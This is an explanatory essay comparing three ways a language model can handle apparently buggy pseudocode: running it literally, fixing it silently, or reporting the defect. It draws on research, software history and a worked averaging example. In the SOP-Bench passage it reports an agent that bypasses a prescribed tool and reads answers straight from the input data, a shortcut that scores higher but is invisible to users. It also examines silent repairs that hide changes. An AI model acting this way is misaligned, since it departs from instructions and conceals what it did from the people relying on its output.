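# Buggy pseudocode in prompts: run it as written, fix it silently, or run it and report the defect

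## The problem: a procedure that seems to contain a mistake

People often tell a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, how to do a task as well as what they want from it. The prompt, the text they give the model, then contains a procedural specification, which gives the steps as program code, a numbered procedure or pseudocode. *Prompting with Pseudo-Code Instructions* (Mishra, Kumar et al., 2023) describes pseudocode as an informal set of code-like constructs that people can read easily but a computer cannot necessarily run. Pseudocode uses loops, conditions and variables from programming languages but leaves out much of the detail that a real program needs.

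Such procedures sometimes contain mistakes. For example, a loop may stop one item too early, or a step may rely on a tool that does not exist. An ordinary computer runs the code as written or halts with an error, but a language model can often guess what the author meant. It can then follow either the text or its guess, with or without reporting the problem. People disagree about which of these it should do.

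### Why people write procedures into prompts

People usually write prompts in pseudocode to avoid ambiguity. Mishra and colleagues rewrote the instructions for 132 language tasks as Python-style pseudocode and tried them on four models. Compared with ordinary English, pseudocode raised scores on classification tasks by 7 to 16 points, and across all tasks it brought the answers 12 to 38 percent closer to the reference answers. The models were tiny by today's standards and had no training in following instructions, so we can't infer much about current systems from the size of the gain.

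The same motive still applies to newer models. In *PromptMN*, Dovdon (2026) proposes a notation of short labels, such as %goal, %if and %repeat, that an author adds to ordinary prose. In a demonstration on a few examples, current models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, followed loops, conditions and a test for prime numbers in this notation without special training.

*AIOS Compiler* (Xu, 2024) went further and treated the language model as an interpreter, a program that reads and executes another program. Xu chose a language model because it can handle vague and wordy instructions, which a conventional interpreter cannot. The same ability also lets the model treat its instructions as possibly mistaken.

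Two studies found many defects in instructions written for AI systems. *SkillSpec* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examined 515 agent skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and scripts that people install so that an AI system can do a particular task. Automated tests and a manual review confirmed 763 defects in 239 of the skills, or 46 percent. The sample came from heavily downloaded skills and a benchmark, so the percentage may not hold for skills in general. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, Calboreanu (2026) had Claude audit the prompt files of a single working system and found 51 inconsistencies in 7,152 lines, about seven per thousand.

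Many such faults go unnoticed because the model makes up for them. Zhang and colleagues re-examined 197 cases in which their reviewers had rejected a suspected defect in written instructions. In 39 of these cases, the instructions did seem to have a gap or an error, but the model following them used common sense to make up for it.

### Three jobs

The effect of a mistake depends on what the user has asked for. Often the user gives a procedure and an input and asks only for the output. The model can work through the steps itself, tracking each variable as a person would with pencil and paper, or it can turn the pseudocode into a program and run that.

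*DuET* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared running code with having a model work through pseudocode, using programming problems for which the models had written both. When GPT-4-Turbo, a model from 2024, had written correct code, running it necessarily gave the right output every time. Working through the pseudocode gave the right output 86.7 percent of the time, because the model sometimes made mistakes in its reasoning. When the code contained an error, running it gave the right output only 39.4 percent of the time. None of these failures was an attempt to correct a mistake. So when a model is given buggy pseudocode and its answer departs from the written steps, the departure may be a deliberate repair or a slip.

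Other users want the program itself, to keep and run later. Rahman, Koana and Danish (2026), in *Pseudo2CodeQA*, built a benchmark of 300 such tasks. They grade each program separately for correctness and for adherence to the pseudocode. Because they built the pseudocode, the reference solution and the tests to agree with one another, a good program can do well on both. If the pseudocode contained a mistake, a faithful translation would fail tests of what the pseudocode's author wanted, and a corrected one would lose marks for adherence. The choice also has longer-lasting effects than in a single calculation, since the program will go on to process inputs that nobody has looked at yet. A silent correction can cause what programmers who rewrite existing software call behaviour drift, an unrequested change in what a program does that is introduced during the rewriting.

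The remaining job is to act, which falls to AI agents, language models that can use tools to look up records, send messages and change files. Companies give agents the standard operating procedures that they would give to staff, and *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of such procedures. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) used it to compare two ways of giving an agent a procedure. An agent with the whole text in its prompt can look ahead, reorder steps and work around an error, while an agent that receives one step at a time sees too little of the procedure to compensate for its faults. Whoever chooses the method when building the system can therefore partly determine how the agent handles a mistake.

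### An example: the average that leaves out a score

Take a short routine for averaging test scores, in a notation where the first item of a list is number 1.

```
total = 0
for i from 1 to length(scores) - 1:
    total = total + scores[i]
return total / length(scores)
```

Suppose the scores are 80, 90, 70 and 60. The loop stops after adding the first three, which total 240. The last line divides that sum by 4, so the routine returns 60.

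The procedure seems to contain a mistake, because it adds three scores but divides by four. This is a suspected defect, a place where the written procedure seems not to do what its author wanted. The intended procedure is the one the author meant to write, which the model can only infer.

One inference is that the loop stops too early. In the many programming languages that number list items from 0, a loop that ends at length minus 1 covers every item. An author used to this could easily write the same limit for a list that starts at 1 and leave out the last score. Programmers call this an off-by-one error. With the loop corrected, the total is 300 and the answer is 75.

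But perhaps the author left out the last score on purpose, say because it came from a practice test, and then forgot to adjust the divisor. In that case the loop is right, and the final line should divide 240 by 3, which gives 80. The routine can therefore be repaired in two ways, and nothing in it shows which one the author intended.

The result of 60 may even be correct. A teacher might have voided the last test and decided to count it as zero. The suspected defect would then be a false alarm, because the author intended it.

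The general case is easy to write down. Let *n* be the number of scores, *x* the last score and *S* the sum of all the others:

- as written, the routine returns *S* / *n*
- with the loop corrected, it returns (*S* + *x*) / *n*
- with the divisor corrected, it returns *S* / (*n* − 1)

Correcting the loop adds *x* / *n* to the result, here 60 / 4 = 15. With a thousand scores out of 100, neither repair could change the result by more than 0.1, and hardly anyone reading the output would notice. If the last score is 0, the written routine and the corrected loop give the same result, so a test on one list can miss the problem.

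### Two questions, four policies

A model given this routine has to decide whether to run it as written or corrected, and whether to tell the user about the problem. These two decisions are independent, so there are four combinations.

| Version run | User hears nothing | User hears about the problem |
|---|---|---|
| The written one | **Running as written:** "60." | **Run-and-report:** "60. The loop stops before the last score, but the division counts all four. If you want all four scores, the average is 75. If you meant to leave the last one out, divide by 3 and it is 80." |
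| A corrected one | **Silent repair:** "75." | **Repair-and-report:** "75. This includes the fourth score, which the loop as written skips. The original steps give 60." |

The main dispute is over whether a model should run buggy pseudocode as written, fix it silently, or run it and report the defect. A fourth option, fixing the bug and reporting the fix, gets less attention, but it helps separate two possible objections to silent repair. One is that the model hides the change, which doesn't apply if it reports the fix. The other is that the model has to guess the author's purpose, which applies even if it reports the fix. AI developers' published guidance for their models is relevant to both objections.

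Either form of repair also requires the model to pick an intended procedure, and it could as easily pick 80 as 75. If it picks wrongly and doesn't mention the repair, the user gets a number that matches neither the written steps nor their purpose. Run-and-report requires no such choice, but the model must name the suspected defect, where it is and what difference it makes, rather than just say "There may be an issue with your code."

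Schabert and Peters found a faulty tool in an SOP-Bench procedure that has an agent check a warehouse package's barcode. The tool decided whether the barcode matched by whether the order number was even, and it disagreed with the benchmark's answer key in 62 of 150 test cases. When the model DeepSeek V3.2 received the steps one at a time, it used the tool as instructed and scored 45 percent. With the whole procedure in its prompt, it bypassed the tool, read the barcode result straight from the input data and scored 57 percent. The fault was in the tool, not the written steps, and the bypass looks more like a shortcut than a deliberate fix. Still, the run that ignored the procedure scored higher, and a user who saw only the final answers could not have told the two runs apart.

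A model can also stop and ask which version the user wants, and this matters most when an action cannot be undone. Zhang and colleagues describe a skill for making audiobooks whose code joins audio files into one and then deletes the originals, a step missing from its instructions. A comment in the code describes the deletion as cleaning up temporary files, so the skill's author may have expected only disposable fragments. But a user who gave it their only copy of a recording would lose that copy.

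### Kinds of suspected defect

*A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) groups defects by the part of the prompt or interaction that goes wrong, from unclear intent to bad formatting. Zhang and colleagues use four types: wrong requirements, missing constraints, conflicting instructions, and steps or code that depart from a sound description. Of the 417 defects they confirmed in code, 382 were of the last type. Both schemes help an author who wants to fix a procedure, but a model deciding what to do with one needs to know how strongly the text suggests a single intended procedure, because that affects how likely a repair is to be right. The harm a wrong guess would do also matters.

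Plain typos leave almost no doubt about what the author meant. If the third line of the scores routine read "totl = total + scores[i]", nobody would think the author wanted a second variable. Some naming errors are more serious than they look. In the system that Calboreanu audited, one agent labelled a value "priority_score", but the next agent had instructions to look for "fix_priority". Each file was correct on its own, but the mismatch could have left the second agent with nothing to sort and no error message to explain why.

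**Steps that contradict a stated goal** give the model evidence about the intended result. If the routine had the heading "Average of all the scores", 75 would be by far the best guess. Zhang and colleagues assume that a skill's description states what its author wants, and they compare the steps and code with it. One skill's description offers a thorough security audit, but its script examines nothing and always reports success with an empty list of findings. They still treat a mismatch as a hypothesis to check, which is right because the description may be out of date. Twelve of Calboreanu's 51 defects were leftover references to a ticketing arrangement that the system's designers had since changed. A model that "corrected" the steps to fit text like that would restore the old behaviour.

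**Steps that are odd but possible** are the hardest to judge, and the scores routine without a heading is one of them. Nandi and colleagues give an example from a real clinic's procedure for registering patients. In step 4, staff verify insurance three to seven days before the appointment, and in step 6 they verify it again before check-in, with no reason given. The second check may well be deliberate, since cover can lapse within a week, but it may also be left over from an earlier draft. In the experience of Nandi and colleagues, industrial procedures are full of passages like this.

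**Steps that cannot be run at all** rule out the first policy, running the procedure as written. If the loop's limit were length plus 1, the routine would need a fifth score that does not exist, and the model would have to repair the step, ask about it or report that it could not continue. Schabert and Peters found wrong tool names in some of their procedures before their main experiment, and an agent cannot call a tool that does not exist. Whether a step can run may also depend on the input. The scores routine runs on any list with at least one score, but it divides by zero on an empty list.

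## The case for running the procedure as written

A procedure with a suspected defect usually still runs. The argument for running it unchanged is that a model has only the text, which seldom explains why a step is there, what the output is for or what else relies on it. Running the scores routine as written gives 60.

### The author may know something the model doesn't

An author has the right to decide what a procedure does, and usually knows things about it that they don't write down. For example, a teacher who has voided the last test has no reason to explain that to a language model.

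A well-known failure in encryption software shows how badly a sensible-looking correction can go. In 2006 a maintainer of Debian, a version of Linux, was investigating warnings about OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The warnings came from Valgrind, a tool that checks running programs for memory errors. OpenSSL was reading memory before storing anything in it. That is normally a mistake, but *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (Cox, 2008) recounts that OpenSSL's developers had done it on purpose in at least three places. They hoped the leftover data would add a little randomness to the pool the library uses to make keys.

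The maintainer proposed removing two lines of code that looked almost identical but, as the Linux news site LWN explained, had very different effects. One of them mixed all new data into the pool, so removing it shut out the good data along with the leftovers. Almost the only unpredictable input left was the process ID, the number a computer gives each running program. Debian's key generator could then produce only 32,767 different keys of a given type and size, and nobody noticed for almost two years. Cox could not think of a plausible test that would have caught the bug, because the numbers from any single run still looked random.

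The maintainer had asked first, though, quoting the two lines on the developers' mailing list and admitting to not knowing what removing them would do. Those who replied were in favour, apparently including an OpenSSL developer. So authors can forget what their own code is for, and asking them doesn't always help. But the case still shows that someone can correctly notice that a step is odd and then fix it the wrong way.

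Authors make mistakes, and *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) tests how code models respond to confident instructions to change the wrong part of a program. Defenders of literal execution can accept that an author doesn't want the mistake, but they would still leave the correction to the author, partly because a model that starts correcting may change more than the defect.

Stoica, Rebedea and Mihaescu (2026), in *Large Language Models for Programming*, gave three OpenAI models, the newest of them GPT-5.1, incorrect programming contest entries and told them to change as few lines as possible. The models still tended to change more lines than the contestants had when fixing their own entries, and sometimes wrote a new solution. When the contestant's fix was large, the model's was sometimes smaller. Stoica and colleagues asked for these fixes, so they measured the size of the repairs, not how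 often models make them unasked.

The argument from authority is weaker when the user isn't the author. Someone who installs an agent skill from the internet has no special knowledge of its odd steps, and the author isn't there to explain them. Running the skill as written respects the author's choices, but the user may care more about getting a good result.

### A repair can destroy the evidence

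Sometimes the user needs the faulty result. Suppose a school finds an average of 60 on a student's record and suspects the routine that calculated it. Staff give a model the routine and the student's four scores. If the model runs the routine as written and answers 60, the school has found the source of the problem. If the model silently corrects the loop and answers 75, the routine appears sound and the staff look for the error elsewhere.

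An output is evidence about a procedure only if a faulty version and a sound one would give different outputs. If the model silently repairs the routine, both versions give 75, so the school can't use the answer to judge whether the routine has a mistake.

The same thing happens in other kinds of checking:

- A teacher who has a model trace a student's pseudocode could give full marks for a loop that stops too early.
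- A researcher trying to reproduce a published average of 60 from the published steps would get 75, and might conclude that the original team had misapplied its method, when the method itself was at fault.
- Software testers sometimes plant known bugs in a program to see how many their tests catch. If a model repaired a planted bug while rewriting the program, the tests would pass and the testers would count the bug as missed.

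This argument assumes that a model can follow faulty steps accurately, which only experiments can settle. It also applies only to users who are examining the procedure. Someone who just wants an average has no use for evidence about the procedure, and the model often can't tell from the prompt which kind of user it has.

### Repairs vary from run to run

If a procedure has no random steps, running it accurately as written always gives the same answer for the same input. Repairing it first can give different answers, because the same bug can be fixed in more than one way. Suppose a model corrects the loop in the scores routine 70 percent of the time, answering 75, and corrects the divisor the other 30 percent, answering 80. Two independent runs would agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 and disagree 42 percent of the time.

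Er, İlhan and Kuran (2025), in *Analyzing the Instability of Large Language Models in Automated Bug Injection*, found this kind of variation when they asked GPT-4 to fix bugs in 20 short programs. They ran the same prompt three times for each program at temperature zero. For seven of the programs, some fixes passed the tests and others failed.

Models much newer than GPT-4 still differ in which faults they can repair. *Hype Meets Reality* (2026) tested three OpenAI models on 19 faulty Simulink designs, which are diagrams that engineers use to specify control systems. Each model produced valid repairs for four designs, but not all for the same four. GPT-5.4-mini repaired one that the newer GPT-5.5 failed to repair in five runs. Both studies could use tests to reject bad repairs, but people who type pseudocode into a prompt seldom supply tests.

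Models make mistakes, so their results can vary even when they run the procedure as written. But a literal run has a single right answer, which anyone can check by working through the steps by hand. A repair has no such standard unless the author says what the procedure was for.

### Other software may rely on the mistake

Software is bug-compatible when it deliberately reproduces a fault in an earlier system because other programs or files depend on that fault. Excel, for example, wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. According to Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year*, the mistake began in an earlier spreadsheet program, Lotus 1-2-3, where it made leap years easier to handle. Excel copied it so that people could move worksheets between the two programs.

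Excel stores a date as a count of days from the start of 1900 and wrongly includes a 29 February in that year, so every later count is one too high. Microsoft judged that correcting the error would do more harm than leaving it. It says a correction would shift almost all the dates in existing worksheets by a day, change the results of some formulas and break compatibility with other programs. The only problem with leaving the error is that the day-of-the-week function is wrong for dates before 1 March 1900, which few people use.

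*Software Engineering at Google* calls the general principle Hyrum's law. Once enough people use a system, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever its documentation promises. The book's example is the hash table, which stores items and usually guarantees no particular order. Programmers rely on the order anyway. Some languages now shuffle it to stop them, and some code even uses the shuffled order as a source of random numbers.

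Other code could come to depend on the scores routine's wrong output in the same way. Suppose a colleague notices that the averages are too low and, instead of fixing the routine, writes a report script that adds back the last score's missing share, here 15 points. The reports then correctly show 75. If a model later runs the routine with the loop corrected, the script adds 15 to 75 and the reports show 90.

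Models can break such dependencies even when told to preserve them. In *When Modernization Breaks Working Code*, Mahmud, Khondaker and colleagues (2026) asked five models to update 100 old PHP files without changing their behaviour. Before the update, 83 of the files passed every behaviour test, but only 59 did after the best model's changes. In one file, Gemini 2.5 Pro's version raised an exception where the original returned an error object that the rest of the program expected. An exception halts a program unless other code catches it.

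The models date from 2025 or earlier, and most of the newly failed tests came from files that no longer loaded, which is a result of bad coding rather than misguided repair. The error object is more relevant because nothing in the file showed that other code expected it, so a programmer who saw only that file could easily have mistaken the change for an improvement.

This argument is stronger the longer the procedure stays in use. Google's engineers accept that short-lived code can safely rely on a hash table's order. Similarly, a prompt that someone runs once and deletes has no dependents, while a procedure that a company runs every night may have many.

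### Where "as written" runs out

Even careful copying can change what a procedure does. In 2026 Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from Zig into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) considered the least risky approach to be a mechanical translation that changed behaviour as little as possible. The translation still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a needed step sat inside a check that Zig runs in every version of the program. Rust leaves the equivalent check out of the finished version, so the step no longer ran there.

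Pseudocode has no official rules, and no compiler to settle what each line does as Zig and Rust have, so its meaning can be unclear before anyone suspects a defect. Without the note that lists start at 1, a reader of the scores routine would have to guess whether they start at 1 or 0. The reader would also have to guess whether a loop "from 1 to 3" includes 3 or stops before it, as the comparable Python loop does. For the scores 80, 90, 70 and 60, running the routine literally could therefore give four results.

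| First item | Loop includes its upper limit | Loop stops before its upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Number 1 | 240 / 4 = 60 | 170 / 4 = 42.5 |
| Number 0 | 220 / 4 = 55 | 160 / 4 = 40 |

Running the procedure also requires choosing a kind of division. If the third score were changed to 71, the routine, on its original reading, would return 241 / 4, which is 60.25 in Python. In C, dividing one whole number by another drops the remainder, so the result would be 60.

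One reply is that prompt writers can state their conventions, as exam boards already do. Cambridge International's *Pseudocode Guide for Teachers* defines separate types for whole numbers and for numbers with a fractional part. Pearson Edexcel's *Pseudocode command set* (2018) has rules for mixing the two, and a 2023 copy lists "/" for ordinary division and "DIV" for division that drops the remainder. A prompt writer could specify these things in a sentence.

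If the author doesn't specify a reading, a defender would have the model choose the usual one for that style of notation, even if another gives a more sensible answer. It seems workable to call it repair, not interpretation, when the model has to change the text. If the loop ran from 0 to length(scores) - 1, any competent reader would assume that lists start at 0, because that makes sense of the loop, and the text allows that reading. Answering 75 can look equally charitable, but none of the four readings in the table gives 75, so the model would have to change the text to get it.

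Running the procedure as written doesn't help when a step has no meaning. Without the routine's first line, "total = 0", the loop tries to add a score to a variable that doesn't exist. Python stops with an error, while PHP prints a warning, treats the missing value as zero and returns 60, so there is no single literal result. Sumner describes a similar case in Bun, where the translation copied an off-by-one error that could write past the end of a list. Rust halts the program at that point, but the old Mac and Linux versions had no such check and would have written into whatever memory came next.

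A model that runs the procedure literally can at best stop here and name the failed step, as Python does, which means it must report at least some defects to the user.

### Literal execution does not require silence

Ordinary programming tools also report defects that don't stop a program. Many compilers warn about suspicious lines but still compile them as written. PHP runs some outdated features and issues notices that programmers should replace them. Valgrind ran OpenSSL's odd code unchanged and reported it.

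A defender can answer that these tools keep warnings separate from the program's output, whereas a chat reply is often a single stream of text. If a script expects the number 60, an added sentence about loop limits could make it fail. Too many warnings also cause trouble. One participant in the OpenSSL discussion described a flood of warnings, and Debian's weak keys came from an attempt to silence them.

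These are good reasons to keep warnings few and to put them where they won't corrupt the output. They don't justify silence when a model has noticed a likely mistake and a person will read its reply. Having authority over the procedure doesn't much help an author who doesn't know about the mistake. Suppose a teacher meant to average all four scores, and the model notices that the loop is too short but replies only with 60. It has followed the teacher's instructions but withheld something the teacher would want to know and has no reason to look for.

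## The case for fixing the mistake without comment

Defenders of silent repair argue that a teacher who asks for an average wants the number, and the routine is only a way of getting it. If the written steps would miss their purpose and the model can infer what the author meant, they think it should carry out the intended procedure and give the result. It needn't mention the correction, just as a shop assistant needn't point out a spelling mistake on a shopping list.

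### Slips with one obvious correction

The argument is strongest for plain typos, such as "totl = total + scores[i]" in the scores routine. That line never changes the total, so even with the right loop limit, running the routine exactly as written would give 0 / 4 = 0. A teacher would want 75 instead, even if the 0 came with an explanation.

People do make such slips when they write pseudocode. In *Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation*, Zhong, Stern and Klein (2020) used 18,356 short programs from a programming contest site. Paid crowd workers had described the programs line by line in pseudocode, and the researchers' system tried to turn the descriptions back into code. In 32 percent of the programs, at least one line had no candidate translation that did the same thing as the original code. The researchers examined 200 of these lines, chosen at random. In 15 percent of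 them the worker had mistyped a variable name, such as "lfg" for "flg", and in another 23.5 percent the pseudocode was wrong.

These shares cover only the lines that a much weaker system than today's failed on, so they don't show how often people make mistakes in pseudocode. The workers were also describing someone else's finished program rather than writing a procedure they wanted to run. But the original code shows what each line should have said, so there is no need to guess what was a mistake.

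The case for silent repair is much stronger for the typos than for the wrong lines. Anyone who sees "lfg" in a program with a variable called "flg" can correct it. But one of the wrong lines read "set ans = 25*length of s", where the original program added that amount to ans. Both are sensible instructions, so a model would need the rest of the program, and perhaps the contest problem, to know that there was a mistake. In the sample, the wrong lines outnumbered the mistyped names by 47 to 30.

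### What a comment costs

Even a correct comment takes time to read. Someone who pastes in a rough procedure with six typos would have to read through six notes to reach the answer, and a reader who gets many trivial notes may stop reading them.

A simple calculation shows when a comment is worth its cost. Suppose the model is going to repair the procedure anyway. Let *q* be the chance that the repair is wrong, *L* the cost of a wrong repair that the user never hears about, and *c* the cost of reading a comment. If a comment would always let the user catch a wrong repair, silence is better when

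*q* × *L* < *c*

Suppose a comment takes five seconds to read. If an unnoticed wrong repair would waste a minute, fixing mistakes silently saves time on average as long as fewer than one repair in 12 is wrong. If it would waste an hour, the threshold drops to one in 720. The chance of repairing "totl" wrongly is close to zero, so a silent fix saves time in both cases. Users also skip some comments and miss some of the mistakes that comments would reveal, which makes comments less useful.

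A defect report or a comment on a repair can also break a program that reads the reply. Running the "totl" version as written without comment avoids that, but the program would then receive 0, accept it as a valid number, and pass it on. Of the policies, only silent repair gives the program 75 and nothing else.

### Precedents in computing

Programmers have been building systems that correct their users' mistakes since the 1960s. Most of these systems also showed the user what they had changed, so they are precedents for fixing mistakes, but not for doing so without comment.

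| System | What it corrected | What the user saw |
|---|---|---|
| DWIM, in the Interlisp programming system | Misspelled names and misplaced parentheses | A message about almost every correction, and often a request for approval |
| Cornell's PL/C compiler | Missing punctuation and other errors | An error message and the corrected line |
| Web browsers | Stray, unclosed and badly nested HTML tags | Nothing on the page, though separate checking tools report errors |
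| Network software that follows the robustness principle | Faulty or ambiguous messages from other computers | Often nothing |

DWIM stands for "Do What I Mean". In a passage reprinted in The Daily Omnivore's *Do What I Mean* (2012), its designers explain that a user "should not be stopped and forced to correct himself" when the correction is obvious. They object to interrupting users, not to informing them, so the passage is not an argument for silent repair.

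The *DWIM* chapter of the Interlisp-D Reference Manual gives an example in which a user defines a factorial function with five mistakes and asks for the factorial of 3. DWIM corrects each mistake as the program reaches it, prints a line such as "ITIMS [IN FACT] -> ITIMES", and returns 6. DWIM printed its corrections in both its trusting and cautious modes. Trusting mode made most corrections without prompting the user, while cautious mode, the default, prompted the user first but usually went ahead if the user didn't answer in time. The manual lists a few changes made without a message, such as expanding a quotation mark into the longer instruction it stands for, but users typed that shorthand on purpose, so there was no mistake to report.

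DWIM also acted only after a program had stopped at a name the system didn't recognise. The manual therefore argues that a wrong correction did no harm, since the user would have had to deal with the error anyway and could undo the change. It allows one exception, a correction that starts a destructive computation before the user can interrupt, but says this had not yet happened. The manual's argument doesn't cover a model that repairs pseudocode that already runs. The original scores routine runs without error and returns 60, so DWIM would not have changed it.

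An IBM compiler from the same era came closer to silent repair, with poor results. *My first PL/I program* (Horning Tales, 2006) recounts how the computer scientist Jim Horning wrote his first PL/I program in 1967 and ran it through IBM's F compiler, which always changed faulty input into valid PL/I and then ran it. One line should have printed the title "PL/I VERSION OF MSP ANALYZER", but Horning had typed double quotation marks where PL/I needed single ones. The compiler took the line for an assignment and inserted an equals sign, then deleted the quotation marks and everything in the title except "PL/I". The line now divided a variable called PL by a variable called I. The variable I was zero, so the program crashed with a division error, although Horning didn't know of any divisions in it.

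The compiler produced perhaps 100 pages of error messages and memory contents. But the messages were about the program as the compiler had already altered it, and as far as Horning remembers, they didn't list the alterations. Each repair made some sense given the line left by the previous one, but together the repairs turned a title into a division.

PL/C, which Cornell University introduced in 1970 for teaching, was more open about its corrections. *Design and implementation of a diagnostic compiler for PL/I* (Conway and Wilcox, 1973) describes a compiler that finished translating every program and kept running it until the errors reached a limit set by the user. Students at the time submitted their programs on punched cards and could wait hours for the output, so stopping at the first missing comma would have wasted the wait. PL/C was a repair-and-report compiler, printing each error followed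 by the words "PL/C USES" and the line it had put in place of the student's.

PL/C's corrections were often wrong. *The 'usage: ...' message* (Shah, 2024) quotes the programmer Rob Pike, who remembers that PL/C rarely fixed the actual problem but did find more errors in each run, which he thought helpful. Shah remembers students who had copied the "PL/C USES" lines into their programs and were confused when the programs still didn't work. So users can trust a wrong repair even when they are told about it.

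### The best precedent for silence

Web browsers repair mistakes in a page's code without telling the reader. The HTML specification allows a browser to give up when it finds an error, but according to Leanpub's *The HTML parser*, no browser does. The most common error in one set of HTML checker logs, analysed in Leanpub's *Conformance checkers*, was a closing tag with nothing to close, at 21 percent of the total. The standard correction is to ignore the tag. A warning would be pointless, because most readers didn't write the page and can't fix it. The same is true of someone who uses a stranger's procedure and only wants the result.

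But browsers repair faulty HTML by published rules instead of guessing what the author meant. WHATWG's *Parsing HTML documents*, part of the standard that browser makers follow, works through cases such as a bold tag that closes before an italic tag inside it. Browsers that follow the rules build the same page from the same faulty code, and an author can look up what they will do. A model has no such rules for repairing pseudocode and may repair it differently on the next run.

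Authors can also find their mistakes, because the standard requires checking tools to report at least one error if a page contains any. Not every program has to repair bad HTML, either. Hickson, who edited the standard, wrote in *several messages about XML syntax and HTML5* that he expected web browsers to recover but wanted checkers and data-mining tools to be allowed to stop. Elsewhere he gave the example of a publishing system that refuses invalid pages because applying the recovery rules can cause "a big mess". So even in HTML, silent repair suits a page's readers better than the people who produce it.

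### The robustness principle and its critics

Under the robustness principle, network software should be conservative in what it sends and liberal in what it accepts. Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, quote an early form from the 1980 specification of the Internet Protocol, which noted that people might interpret the specification differently. A 1996 version added that software should silently discard faulty input when in doubt. Some programmers instead read the principle as advice to repair a faulty message silently, by processing it according to what its sender probably meant.

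*Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413) is a statement from the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises on the internet's technical design. In it, Thomson and Schinazi argue that this kind of tolerance makes protocols worse over time. If most software accepts a fault, the programmers responsible have little reason to correct it. New software then has to accept it too, and the fault eventually becomes part of the unofficial standard. For example, some widely used servers dropped the connection if the opening message of a secure session ended with an empty field. Other programmers had to learn about this bug and arrange their messages to avoid it.

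Pseudocode could decay in a similar way. If a model silently repairs a procedure that a company runs every night, nobody has a reason to correct the text. The procedure then works only as long as the model keeps making the same repair, and switching models could bring the mistake back months after anyone last looked at the text.

Thomson and Schinazi recommend reporting faults to whoever can fix them. They consider programs with human users especially well suited to showing errors. This should be easier with prompts than with protocols, because an author can correct a line of pseudocode in seconds, while a fix to network software may take years to reach every machine.

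They accept some tolerance, such as temporary workarounds where software is hard to update, and they think flexible input can help non-experts, with HTML as their example. The board's approval was "broad but not unanimous" because some people doubted that the advice applied in every situation. The advice applies least to single-use prompts, since a hidden mistake has no later runs to spoil.

### Repairs that go too far

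A silent repair can also add a new mistake. Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement*, tested language models on 200 regression bugs, which are faults that appear when a change breaks something that used to work. In the most successful set-up, GPT-4o received the failing tests and the change that had caused the bug, and it correctly repaired 39. The researchers sorted a sample of 59 failures by cause and classed 11.86 percent as over-repair, meaning the model had removed or restructured correct code when a small change would have been enough.

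That percentage represents seven of the 59 sampled failures. The study doesn't give the share of all repairs that go too far. The result also doesn't show how often models make unrequested repairs, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the researchers had asked it for repairs. It does show how a repair can go wrong without anyone noticing.

One of the seven cases involved a program that reads messages from a device and turns them into position records. A message could end before its two-byte status code. The correct repair was a single guard, a check that at least two bytes remained before the program read the status code. GPT-4o added six guards across four reading steps, including one around the four-byte time value just before the status code.

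The extra guard caused a new error. If only two or three bytes are left when the program reaches the time value, the guard skips reading it but leaves the bytes in place. The next step needs only two bytes, so it reads part of the time as the status code, and the program creates a wrong position record. None of the tests used a message cut off at that point, so the repair passed them all. A user told only that the bug was fixed would have had no reason to check the time value.

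Silent correction can spread mistakes widely, as it has in spreadsheets. Excel converts text that looks like a date into a date without warning, so it turned human gene names such as SEPT2 and MARCH1 into 2 September and 1 March. Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, examined 3,597 papers from 18 journals whose supplementary files included gene lists in Excel, and found converted names in 704 of them (19.6 percent). Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, searched a much wider range of journals and found the problem in 3,436 of 11,117 such papers (30.9 percent).

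These are rates of affected papers, so a paper counts even if only one name in a long list was converted. Still, thousands of authors, and presumably the reviewers who saw the files, missed a change that was visible on the screen. Converting "SEPT2" to a date is probably right for most people who type it, but Excel can't detect that this user studies genes. In 2020 the committee that names human genes gave the affected ones new names, such as SEPTIN2, so geneticists adapted to the software's mistake much as network programmers had adapted to the faulty servers.

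### Who decides what is obvious

A defender can reply that none of this counts against silently fixing obvious slips. Adding six guards to a program goes far beyond correcting a typo, and a careful model would leave odd text alone if it might be a gene name. The Interlisp manual suggests a test when it describes the errors DWIM was meant for as ones that another programmer could correct "without any information about the purpose of the program". A programmer could correct the variable "totl" on that basis, but not the original scores routine, because choosing between 60, 75 and 80 requires knowing what the average is for.

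The test rules out many bad repairs, but under a policy of silence the model itself applies the test. If it wrongly classifies a repair as obvious, it will also omit the comment, so the user is least likely to learn of a repair when the model is confident but mistaken.

Ho and colleagues describe a convincing false alarm that arose when models tried to fix a bug in software that reads schedules in a notation called Quartz. The code set the upper limit at 32 for days of the month and 13 for months. The general-purpose models in the study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, consistently treated these limits as off-by-one errors and reduced them to 31 and 12. Many programmers would probably have done the same. But the limits were deliberate, because Quartz allows a schedule to repeat at an interval as long as the whole range, and the real fault was elsewhere. Tests in the study exposed the wrong repairs. Researchers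 would need to measure how often newer models raise such false alarms.

Even a model that guesses well can hide mistakes. Daly (2023), in *DWIM reference in Lisp In Small Pieces*, quotes a programming textbook's warning that such leniency is dangerous because it hides errors that would otherwise be easy to detect. Suppose a routine keeps two running totals, total_a and total_b, and one line mentions total_c. This may be a typo, or the writer may have forgotten to include the steps for a third total. A lenient system would pick one of the existing totals and carry on, hiding a problem that a strict system would have revealed by stopping.

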